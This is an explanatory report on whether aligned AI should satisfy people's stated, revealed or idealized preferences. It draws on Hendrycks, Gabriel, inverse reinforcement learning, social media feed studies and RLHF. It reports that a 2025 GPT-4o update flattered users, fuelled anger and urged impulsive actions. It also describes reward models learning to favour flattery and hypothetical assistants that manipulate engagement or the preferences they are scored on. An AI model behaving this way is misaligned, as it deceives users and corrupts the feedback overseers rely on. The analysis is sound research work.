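# Stated, Revealed or Idealized Preferences: Which Should Aligned AI Satisfy?

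## The question and the three kinds of preference

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems whose behaviour fits what people want or value. One common proposal is that such a system should satisfy people's preferences. The proposal is incomplete as it stands, because a person's words, choices and informed judgement can point in different directions. Dan Hendrycks, in *Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics*, a chapter of his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives a case about food. Someone expresses a preference for eating healthily but never does it. If they knew all the costs and benefits, they would choose to eat healthily. In Hendrycks's terms this person has a stated preference for healthy food, a revealed preference for unhealthy food and an idealized preference for healthy food. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation.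 The book's title page gives the year 2025, while its website cites it as 2024.)

Suppose this person lets an AI system order their groceries. Based on their past orders, it should buy frozen pizza and crisps. Based on what they say they want, it should buy vegetables, some of which may rot in the fridge. It should also buy vegetables based on what they would choose with full information, but it would have to infer that choice, since no order history or message contains it.

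Assistants of this sort are already on the market. In September 2026 the American grocery company Instacart released Clementine, which turns a message such as "high-protein easy dinners for two" into a filled shopping cart. According to Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026), it learns both from the preferences that customers share and from how they have shopped. Customers can record a diet once in a "preference center" and can ask for their "usuals", which Clementine assembles from past orders. Hendrycks's question arises if a customer selects "vegetarian" and then asks for their usuals, but their past orders regularly include bacon, because the stated preference then conflicts with the revealed one.

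### Three definitions

A preference is a tendency to favour one thing over another. Unlike a desire, it always involves a comparison. A person can simply desire a holiday, but can only prefer a holiday to something else. Saying that a shopper "prefers healthy food" is therefore shorthand. The shopper might favour a salad over a pizza at equal prices, but favour the pizza when the salad costs twice as much or takes forty minutes to make.

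Revealed preferences are the ones people show by choosing. Someone who picks X when they could have had Y instead reveals that they prefer X to Y. In Hendrycks's example, a diner who orders grilled chicken salad from a menu that also offers steak and spaghetti reveals a preference for the salad, at least at that place and time. By contrast, a driver who buys crisps at a petrol station that sells no fruit reveals no preference between crisps and fruit, because fruit was not an option. On the strict version of the account, preference "simply is choice", so there is no hidden preference that the diner's order could misreport. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, relies on revealed preferences.

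Stated preferences are the ones a person would report if asked, for example by a pollster or by a friend choosing a film. Hendrycks also counts the rankings that people give to a model's outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training chatbots on human judgements. The boundary is a little blurry here, because ranking one answer above another is itself a kind of choice. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, discusses RLHF under the heading of revealed preferences. A ranking counts as stated because the person is answering a question about which output is better, and does not have to live with the one they pick.

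The third definition is the least settled. The printed book defines idealized preferences as those a person would have if "suitably informed". The review questions on the book's website, AI Safety Book's *Preferences*, set the higher standard of "perfect information and judgment". The difference matters for the shopper. Many people who live on pizza already know what is in it, and more information about salt would not change what they eat. If idealizing means only adding facts, their idealized preference might still be for pizza. Hendrycks writes that idealized preferences are free from weakness of will, so he must have in mind some improvement in judgement as well as in knowledge. The full set of changes is called the idealization procedure, and it is hard to specify.

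In the food example the stated preference matches the idealized one, but in other cases the revealed preference does, or neither does. One shopper says they want to avoid all fat, because of outdated advice, but keeps buying nuts and olive oil because they taste good. With better information, they would endorse those purchases. Another shopper asks for fruit juice and buys it, in the false belief that it is as good for them as whole fruit. Their stated and revealed preferences agree, but both differ from what they would want if they knew more.

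### Why satisfying a preference might be good for someone

The most obvious reason for an AI system to satisfy people's preferences is that doing so makes their lives go better. Hendrycks defines wellbeing as how well a person's life is going for that person, and compares three accounts of what it consists in. All three leave some room for preferences but disagree about why preferences matter.

Hedonists identify wellbeing with the balance of pleasure over pain. For them, knowledge, health and love are good only as means to pleasure. Hendrycks suggests that lovers of literature might stop valuing reading the classics if they received proof that it made them less happy. On this view, a grocery assistant should care about the shopper's preferences because people tend to prefer what they enjoy, and it should put enjoyment first when the two conflict.

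Objective goods theorists hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and relationships, make a life better whether or not the person cares about them. On this view, health is a reason for the shopper to choose the vegetables. Critics usually object that the view is elitist, or paternalistic, meaning that it permits overriding people's choices for their own supposed good. It seems condescending to tell someone with no interest in art that their life is worse without it. Some defenders answer that the goods benefit only people who enjoy them. Others count autonomy, the ability to decide important matters for oneself, among the goods, so the shopper's decision carries weight even if they choose pizza.

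According to the preference-satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in the satisfaction of preferences, with or without any pleasure. Satisfying preferences matters most directly on this account of wellbeing, and so does the question of which preferences count. In its simplest form, the theory counts every actual preference. Nobody can then prefer what is bad for them, because being well off just means getting what one prefers. If preference is also just choice, whatever the pizza eater chooses is good for them. Theorists who find that hard to believe can restrict the theory to informed preferences, or to higher-order ones (preferences about which preferences to have), and Hendrycks describes the choice among these versions as an open question. Theorists of wellbeing therefore have a reason independent of AI to appeal to idealized preferences, since doing so avoids counting every mistake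 as a benefit.

### Target and evidence

An alignment target is what designers want an AI system to satisfy, and evidence is whatever the system uses to find out what would satisfy that target. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "preferences", and much of the disagreement about preferences in alignment depends on the distinction between them.

Choices and statements can be the preferences an AI system tries to satisfy, or evidence of other preferences. Both are observable. Instacart, for example, has a shopper's order history and dietary settings. An idealized preference is not observable, because it belongs to a hypothetical version of the shopper with more facts or better judgement. A designer who wants an AI system to satisfy idealized preferences must therefore infer them, and the natural place to start is what the actual shopper says and does. Ellis and Huang (2026),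 in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, treat past choices and written prompts as two ways a person can tell an AI agent what they prefer. They point out that a statement can in principle be as precise as the speaker likes, while a limited number of choices usually cannot fully determine a preference.

The distinction changes what counts as a mistake. If the shopper's choices are the target, an assistant that reproduces last month's cart has succeeded. If the choices are evidence, the assistant has to interpret the cart. The shopper may have bought the pizza because they like it best, all things considered, because they didn't know how much salt it contains, or because they knew but were too tired to cook. These explanations fit the same receipt but imply different idealized preferences. To choose among them, the assistant needs some account of how people go wrong, which purchase data alone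 does not supply. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He writes that aligning AI with informed preferences means applying a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences we observe, and that the approach is then "no longer strictly empiricist".

Whether someone treats choices as the target or as evidence also affects how they judge success. Instacart reports that orders placed with Clementine contain more items than its typical basket. On the first view, this is a sign that customers are getting more of what they prefer, but on the second it settles little, because an assistant that was merely good at selling would produce the same figure.

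A related worry is that systems can influence the preferences they measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this worry about the common practice in AI safety research of treating preferences as a fixed target to infer from behaviour or feedback. If success means satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency scores no better than one that shapes what they come to want. An assistant that talked the shopper into wanting whatever was in stock would succeed by that standard, but someone who regarded the shopper's words as evidence would say the assistant had tampered with it.

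One can also treat idealized preferences as evidence of what AI should aim at, rather than as the aim itself. Li notes that economists have long used preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare. Hedonists can take this approach because they see an informed preference as a good clue to what someone will enjoy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. On this view, preferences can serve as proxies for those underlying things, but they are not what AI should ultimately be aligned with.

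The choice of target matters only when the indicators conflict, and it matters more when the assistant acts without checking first. If the shopper asks for coffee, buys it every week and would keep buying it after learning everything there is to know about it, the assistant should order coffee on any of these views.

Developers already write guidance that treats people's words as evidence of what they intend and prefer. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) asks models to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and to understand human intentions and values, so that they can use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how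 conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. This guidance about evidence does not by itself settle whether the preferences to be inferred are the person's actual ones or idealized ones.

### The textbook's verdict

Hendrycks ends by ranking the three kinds. Choices often provide evidence of what is good for a person, but misinformation, manipulation and other factors can distort them. Statements are in some cases a better guide, though it is unclear how to count the different things people say they prefer. Idealized preferences are "a better bet" for capturing what is good for someone, but they can be difficult to find out. He concludes that preferences are important to wellbeing and useful for training AI, but "not a comprehensive solution". The AI Safety Book website gives reasons why they are not: preferences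 may fail to capture factors such as autonomy, different people's preferences may need combining, and satisfying preferences could still lead to unethical outcomes.

Hendrycks compares all three kinds of preference by how well they match what is good for the person. This makes revealed and stated preferences evidence of that good, and he explicitly calls choices evidence. The role of idealized preferences is less clear. Saying that they "capture" what is good for someone could mean that the person's good consists in satisfying them, as a preference-satisfaction theorist would say, or that they track a good that consists in something else, such as enjoyment. Hendrycks takes the second reading seriously, since he allows that a person might get no enjoyment from having their idealized preferences satisfied. He does not choose between the two readings, though an AI designer would eventually have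 to.

### Gabriel's six options

Gabriel makes finer distinctions, considering six answers to the question of what an AI agent should align with. He introduces each answer partly to fix the faults of those before it.

| Target | What the agent does | A difficulty Gabriel raises | Nearest kind in the three-way scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I instruct it to do | Excessive literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for | Stated |
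| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful | Stated, in part |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour reveals I prefer | People make choices that harm them | Revealed |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Harmful aims can survive full information | Idealized |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is best for me, objectively speaking | What is in my interest may still be wrong, as with theft | None |
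| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone must decide which values, and whose | None |

The three-way scheme merges instructions with intentions. A shopper who types "get me dinner for under ten dollars" intends to get a meal, but nine dollars' worth of breadsticks would satisfy the instruction. Both the instruction and the intention are stated preferences if that term covers everything a person tells the system, yet a good assistant's practical skill lies mostly in inferring the intention from the instruction. Gabriel notes that technical researchers broadly agree that they do not want agents to follow instructions extremely literally.

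Gabriel, in turn, has no separate entry for preferences that people report in surveys or ratings, and he describes the most developed accounts of revealed preference as concerned with preferences shown through behaviour "rather than through expressed opinion". A rating in RLHF is neither an instruction nor a purchase, and it fits more naturally in Hendrycks's scheme than in Gabriel's.

Interests and values are not preferences, so they have no counterpart among the three kinds. Hendrycks gives wellbeing and happiness their own sections, on either side of the one on preferences. But Gabriel puts interests and values in the same list as preferences, which shows more clearly that an AI system could aim at a person's good directly and use preferences only to learn about it. Gabriel favours principles anchored in values, partly because they can combine the other options. For example, John Stuart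 Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm others lets the shopper decide about the pizza but stops the assistant from helping to poison a neighbour. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which Gabriel co-wrote, returns to the list and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient for robust alignment. A person may click on a link even though doing so neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

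Gabriel discusses his six options mainly for one person with one agent. If the shopper has a partner who wants the crisps, the assistant must also weigh one person's preferences against another's. Hendrycks leaves that problem to a later discussion of social welfare functions, which combine many people's wellbeing into a single measure. Any method for combining preferences requires a choice about which of each person's preferences to combine, so the question of stated, revealed or idealized preferences arises even with a single shopper. The rest of this report focuses on the single-person case.

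## Revealed preferences: satisfying what people choose

### Samuelson's axiom and Sen's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea behind revealed preference in a 1938 paper, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists had been explaining purchases by supposing that consumers maximise utility, which nobody could observe. Samuelson proposed to start instead from what people buy at given prices. His central assumption, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, was that people choose consistently. If a person buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they never buy the second when they could afford the first.

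Suppose a shopper has $14 a week for frozen pizzas and bags of salad. In the first week a pizza costs $4 and a salad $2, and the shopper spends the $14 on three pizzas and one salad. One pizza and three salads would have cost only $10, so the shopper reveals a preference for the pizza-heavy basket. In the second week the two prices swap, and the shopper spends $14 on one pizza and three salads. This breaks the axiom, because the pizza-heavy basket would now have cost only $10. If pizza had instead risen to $8 while salad stayed at $2, the same purchase would have been consistent, because the pizza-heavy basket would have cost $26.

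The axiom tests only whether choices are consistent. A shopper who buys the same three pizzas every week passes, whether they love pizza or are too tired to cook anything else. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand, so he did not need to know whether the pizza was good for the shopper, but a designer who makes revealed preferences the target of an AI system does.

In 1973 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, that choice alone does not determine preference. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. But the first boy would have taken the small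 apple out of politeness, even though he wanted the large one.

An AI assistant could easily make the second boy's mistake. It might see someone order the cheapest dish whenever a friend is paying, then wrongly order the same dish for them when they eat alone.

### The case for following choices

Hendrycks gives two reasons to rely on what people choose. Choices can be observed, so an observer doesn't have to guess what someone prefers. And if people are usually the best judges of what is good for them, a system that follows their choices avoids paternalism. Gabriel adds some practical reasons, which are that a system has access to data about behaviour, can use them to react in real time, and can draw on a long tradition of work in welfare economics.

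The argument from paternalism works best when the person is still making the choice. An assistant that removes a pizza the shopper put in the cart has overridden the shopper. But when the assistant fills the cart itself from last month's orders, the shopper has made no choice this week for it to respect. The assistant is predicting what the shopper would choose, and it could be wrong. Even someone who cares only about autonomy should therefore treat the order history as evidence of what the shopper would choose.

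### False beliefs and weakness of will

People sometimes choose things they don't want because they are mistaken about what they are getting. In one of Hendrycks's examples, someone buys a used car that turns out to be defective, perhaps because the seller lied. The buyer doesn't prefer defective cars, just as a chess player who loses to a stronger opponent doesn't prefer losing. Hendrycks concludes that choices reveal preferences between options as the person understands them, and that understanding may be wrong.

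A defender of revealed preference could accept this and say instead that the buyer chose a car that seemed reliable and the chess player chose moves that seemed good. But the observer then needs to know what the person believed, and behaviour alone may not show it. A player who overlooks a threat to their queen and a parent who is letting a six-year-old win could make the same moves.

A smoker who wants to quit may have no false beliefs about cigarettes. Hendrycks attributes their smoking to weakness of will, meaning that each time they light a cigarette, they may be acting against a genuine preference to stop. A strict revealed-preference theorist could answer that the smoker prefers each cigarette at the moment of lighting it, and that the wish to quit is only talk. But the smoker may also act on that wish by buying nicotine patches on Monday, then buy cigarettes on Tuesday. Both purchases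 are choices, so the theorist needs some further principle, such as giving more weight to decisions made away from temptation, to say which one shows what the smoker really prefers.

### Manipulated and adapted preferences

Other people can also change what someone chooses. Hendrycks's examples run from advertising and social pressure to cults that brainwash their members into wanting to kill themselves. An AI adviser could manipulate people less conspicuously, for example by presenting a list of options that looks complete but omits one its designer doesn't want the user to consider.

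It is surprisingly hard for a preference-satisfaction theorist to say what is wrong with manipulating people's preferences. On the simplest version of the theory, satisfying any actual preference counts as a benefit. If an advertisement makes someone want junk food, then eating it benefits them. A theorist who holds this version therefore can't give the natural answer, which is that manipulators get people to prefer things that are bad for them.

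Hendrycks considers two explanations of why manipulation is bad. The first is that happiness matters as well as, or instead of, preference satisfaction, so manipulation is bad when it leaves people less happy. The second comes from a case in which a doctor lies to a patient, telling him he will probably die soon unless he loses weight. The patient loses the weight and becomes healthier. Anyone who still objects to the lie cannot be objecting only to a loss of enjoyment, and Hendrycks suggests they may value autonomy for its own sake, whatever the patient prefers.

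A preference theorist can reply that most people already prefer not to be deceived, so the doctor's lie frustrates that preference even though it helps satisfy others. This reply handles the doctor's case quite well, but it works less well for someone who grew up inside a cult and never formed the preferences that the cult would have had to override. It also requires the theorist to count preferences about how one's preferences form, which a record of purchases is unlikely to contain.

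The problem is more serious when an AI system both shapes preferences and is scored on satisfying them. Hendrycks notes that a chatbot developer might treat engagement (how much people use the product) as a proxy for revealed preference. A chatbot could then raise its score by being friendly and then turning distant, which would make users want friendliness that it could provide.

Preferences can also adapt to hardship without anyone intending it. Gabriel draws on Sen's later work to argue that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up with more. They want less because they wrongly believe they can't expect more. Someone who has always been short of money might never look at the fresh fish, even after getting a better job, and an assistant that learned from their old orders would keep leaving it out of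 new ones. Gabriel warns that an AI system could thus act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) turns the idea of revealed preference into a procedure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns numbers to actions or outcomes, and the system learns to behave in ways that score highly. IRL works backwards from behaviour to the reward function:

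1. Record what a person does and the situations in which they do it.
2. Assume a model of how someone with a given reward function would act.
3. Search for a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour likely under that model.
4. Have the AI system act so as to maximise that reward, including in new situations.

The last step carries an obvious risk. As Hendrycks points out, someone who prefers ice cream for dessert may not want it at every meal. The second step causes a deeper difficulty. If the model assumes that people always choose what is best by their own lights, it will read every lapse as a preference. Most researchers therefore allow for mistakes, usually with a formula called the Boltzmann choice rule:

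P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, and U(c) is the utility the person expects from it. The number β measures how reliably they choose the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, the person chooses at random when β is zero, and their choices approach perfect consistency as β grows towards infinity.

Suppose someone picks crisps over fruit 73% of the time, so the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds equal exp(β × D), where D is the utility of crisps minus the utility of fruit. Since exp(1) is also about 2.7, β × D must be about 1. The data determine only this product, so many different pairs of values for β and D fit the same choices.

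| β | D | What the person is like | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Usually chooses what they prefer | Crisps |
| 2 | 0.5 | Has a weaker preference but follows it more reliably | Crisps |
| −1 | −1 | Tends to choose against their preference | Fruit |

The difference between the first two rows is fairly harmless, because an assistant would buy crisps in either case. Unless something else fixes the scale of utility, the rows differ only in their units. Under the third row, the assistant would make the opposite purchase. Watching the person for longer would not rule this row out, because reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Researchers normally exclude it by requiring β to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption about people but not one derived from the data.

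Requiring β to be positive does not solve the smoker's problem either. The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random noise, which should average out over many choices. A smoker who gives in twenty times a day makes the same mistake every time, so an AI using the rule will infer a strong preference for smoking.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. Even an AI system that knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not identify the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The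 proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that standard, some of the simplest explanations of a person are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another is that they get a reward for doing whatever they do, and always take the largest immediate reward. The second is more or less the strict revealed-preference account, on which people want exactly what they choose.

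A sensible explanation has to describe a person's goals and biases, which takes a longer program. But the same behaviour also fits a person who has the opposite goals and acts against them. Reversing both the goals and the way the person pursues them makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity hardly favours the sensible explanation over its opposite. Part of the argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion should hold for any reasonable language.

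They claim that learning from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. They do not conclude that such learning is hopeless. People seem to share many of these assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Gabriel cites this result alongside Sen's 1973 paper when he warns that inferring preferences from behaviour may require controversial assumptions about human rationality.

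*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes assuming resource rationality, which might help separate people's preferences from their errors. According to this hypothesis, people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, and many of their apparent errors follow from those limits. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A system that assumed this would give more weight to a meal that the shopper planned at leisure than to a pizza they ordered after a late shift. It would also have reason to reject the theory that the shopper systematically defeats their own aims. Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences, but many combinations of the two can explain the same choices unless something limits which biases the system may consider.

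I see no conflict between the two positions, since resource rationality is an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But they are less optimistic about using it, and say that explaining biases this way seems extremely difficult in practice. A system that discounts the late-night pizza is treating choices as evidence, and correcting them for error is already a form of idealization. Asking people can provide more evidence, and the experiment by Ellis and Huang in the next section compares choices with written prompts.

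### Evidence from social media feeds

Social media companies have applied revealed preferences on a very large scale. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will click on, share, reply to or linger over, and show the user more of those posts. Researchers can compare the results with what users say they want.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and interact as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types to show how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage with the high-quality sources more often.

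In interviews, the participants also built a feed for one of three fictional users from a set of 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did. Four participants, however, built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, by imagining themselves as the company, and the other two had trouble telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

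The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. The design may also have widened the gap. The researchers told participants to act instinctively as they scrolled against a timer, but to think about an ideal feed in the coin task. A feed built for a fictional user may also reflect what people consider appropriate more than what they want to read themselves.

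Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran an earlier and much larger study using people's real feeds, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025; first reported in a 2023 preprint). They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated each tweet, in random order and without knowing which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

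The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, yet across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore some evidence of what users said they wanted, but a poor guide on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so a company that looked only at behaviour would have judged the algorithm a success.

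Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said they wanted. The resulting lists contained less anger and hostility, but hostility towards the other political side stayed about the same, and fewer tweets came from that side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study captured their feeds only once. Over time the algorithm also influences which accounts people follow, so even the chronological list partly reflects its past recommendations.

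A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some kinds of engagement are more misleading than others. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They compared the values each user professed, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication Republicans showed a slight match.

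Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not yet tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, who rarely replied.

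## Stated preferences: satisfying what people say they want

The studies of social media feeds judged the algorithms by what users said they wanted or valued. Hendrycks argues that such stated preferences are more likely than choices to reflect stable, long-term interests. People are usually away from temptation when they describe what they want, so weakness of will distorts their answers less than it distorts their choices. For example, a shopper planning the week's meals can ask for vegetables with no pizza nearby to tempt them.

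Asking also works when there is no relevant choice to observe. A new customer with no order history can tell a grocery assistant about a peanut allergy before it orders anything.

However, people do not always say what they really want. Hendrycks gives the example of a survey respondent who overstates their commitment to recycling because others expect it. Stated preferences can also be manipulated, since a seller who can persuade someone to buy junk food can probably persuade them to ask for it too.

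Another weakness is that statements often leave out trade-offs. A shopper who says "I want to eat healthily" hasn't told the assistant how much extra money or cooking time they would accept, whereas a purchase at least shows a price they were willing to pay. The shopper can also ask for dinners that are organic, cheap and ready in ten minutes, and if no such dinner exists, the assistant has to guess which condition they would drop.

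People may also not understand the options. Hendrycks imagines a mobile app that asks new users whether it may collect their location all the time or only while they are using it. To answer well, they would need to know how the company uses the data, how advertisers could combine it with other data, what a breach would expose and what local law allows. Someone in a hurry may tap whichever button is larger. Choices have the same problem as statements. The tap is both an answer and a choice with consequences, and the user may be as mistaken about it as someone who buys a car without knowing it is defective.

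### Which preferences should count?

Even when someone sincerely reports a preference they fully understand, it may be unclear whether anyone has reason to satisfy it. Hendrycks raises several such puzzles in his discussion of stated preferences, but most also apply to choices and idealized preferences.

In one example, a traveller exchanges glances with a stranger on a bus and comes to want the stranger's life to go well. The two never meet again, so the traveller will never know whether it did. In another, someone in the 18th century wanted to be famous long after their death. Satisfying these preferences can't give either person any enjoyment, and Hendrycks asks whether enjoyment is what we really care about and preferences are a useful but imperfect guide to it.

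A preference-satisfaction theorist could answer by counting only preferences about one's own life. That would exclude the traveller's wish, but it might not exclude the wish for fame, which is about the person's own reputation. Choices raise the same difficulty, because people give to charity without learning whether the money helped, and write wills to control what happens after they die. An AI system that learned only from its users' ratings would get no feedback on any of these preferences, however much users cared about them.

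Preferences about other people's preferences are hard to count. Suppose two children want the last place on a school trip equally strongly. One has two parents and four grandparents who all want that child to get the place, and the other has no family. If every preference counts once, the first child wins by seven to one. Hendrycks notes that this looks like double counting and unfair to people with few relatives, though one could also say that fairness means counting everyone's preferences equally, including those about others. The problem arises whenever someone combines several people's preferences, whether stated, revealed or idealized.

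Some preferences are malicious, such as a wish that a hated neighbour meet a cruel fate. One could give weight only to morally acceptable preferences, but Hendrycks points out that it is hard to say which preferences are acceptable. Whenever a good is scarce, satisfying one person's preference for it leaves less for someone else, so harm to others can't be enough to disqualify a preference. A better test might be whether the person wants the harm or it is only a side effect. That separates the hateful neighbour from someone who buys the last concert ticket, but a runner who wants to beat a rival is a harder case, because the rival's loss is part of what the runner wants. People also act on malice, for example by slashing a neighbour's tyres, so an assistant that went by what people did instead of what they said would have the same problem.

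The hardest puzzle concerns what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change a person so fundamentally that their preferences change too. Hendrycks mentions becoming a parent, experiencing severe disability and converting to a religion. Suppose someone asks an AI adviser whether to have a child. They now prefer quiet evenings and long trips, but as a parent they might care far more about the child than about either. Hendrycks asks whether the adviser should follow the person's current preferences or the ones they would develop, which they may be unable to predict.

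A person's later preferences can't settle a decision that will shape those preferences. Someone deciding whether to have a child, for example, might end up equally glad whichever they choose. Hendrycks argues that advanced AI systems can't rely on stated preferences alone in such cases, because a statement reflects only who the person is when they make it. But revealed preferences have the same limitation, because a choice also reflects only who the person is at the time.

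### How RLHF uses rankings

In its standard form, RLHF has four steps:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person ranks the answers by quality, usefulness or some other criterion.
3. Developers use many such rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

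In the third step, the reward model's scores have to predict which answer a person will rank higher. The usual formula is:

P(A ranked above B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options, with β set to 1, so it too treats mistakes as random noise. If raters consistently favour answers that flatter them, the reward model will learn to give flattering answers higher scores, as if flattery made them better.

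Hendrycks similarly warns that raters may mark down statements that are true but inconvenient. He also doubts that people can keep judging AI systems as the tasks get harder. It may take too long, or be impossible, for a person to check whether a large program is secure, whether a persuasive argument is also true, or what a policy will do over several decades.

His other main objection is that RLHF usually doesn't account for ethics. A programmer who rates code for speed and correctness teaches the model to write better code, but not to protect the privacy of the people whose data the code handles. This seems to be more an objection to what developers ask raters to judge than to learning from ratings. Developers can ask raters about privacy too, or combine ratings with other signals. In 2025 OpenAI described training its models on several signals, including whether answers were correct, safe,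 consistent with its published guidelines and liked by users.

### Is a ranking a statement or a choice?

Hendrycks and Li classify RLHF rankings differently, and both are partly right, because a rater who ranks outputs is choosing between them but is stating a preference about what they would lead to. For example, a rater who picks the recipe with the more appetising description has chosen between two texts without having to choose which dinner to eat.

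A user who picks one of two recipes and then cooks it is closer to making a real choice, although they still pick before tasting the food. A hired rater is further from a real choice. If they were told to rank answers by accuracy, their ranking may express a judgement about accuracy rather than their own preference.

For alignment, whether rankings of outputs are called stated or revealed preferences matters less than what people knew when they ranked the outputs and whether they had to live with the result. A developer who treats rankings as the target will train a model to produce text that people like when they read it. Treating rankings as evidence of what people want means the developer has to ask whether they would still like the text after acting on it.

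### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with its widely used chatbot, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning overly flattering or agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

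OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal probably amplified the shift because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The episode is therefore not a clean test of training a model on user ratings alone.

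The case shows how user ratings can mislead a company twice, first in training a model and then in testing it. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had helped to shape the model, so their approval in the trial was weak evidence that the training had worked.

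In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later account, it accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. Both responses treat a thumbs-up as evidence about something else, such as whether the answer helped.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

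Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure because a user may take weeks to find out whether advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the outcome instead. They trained some shopping assistants on feedback a simulated customer gave right after a conversation, and others on "hindsight feedback", which the customer gave after also learning whether the product met their needs.

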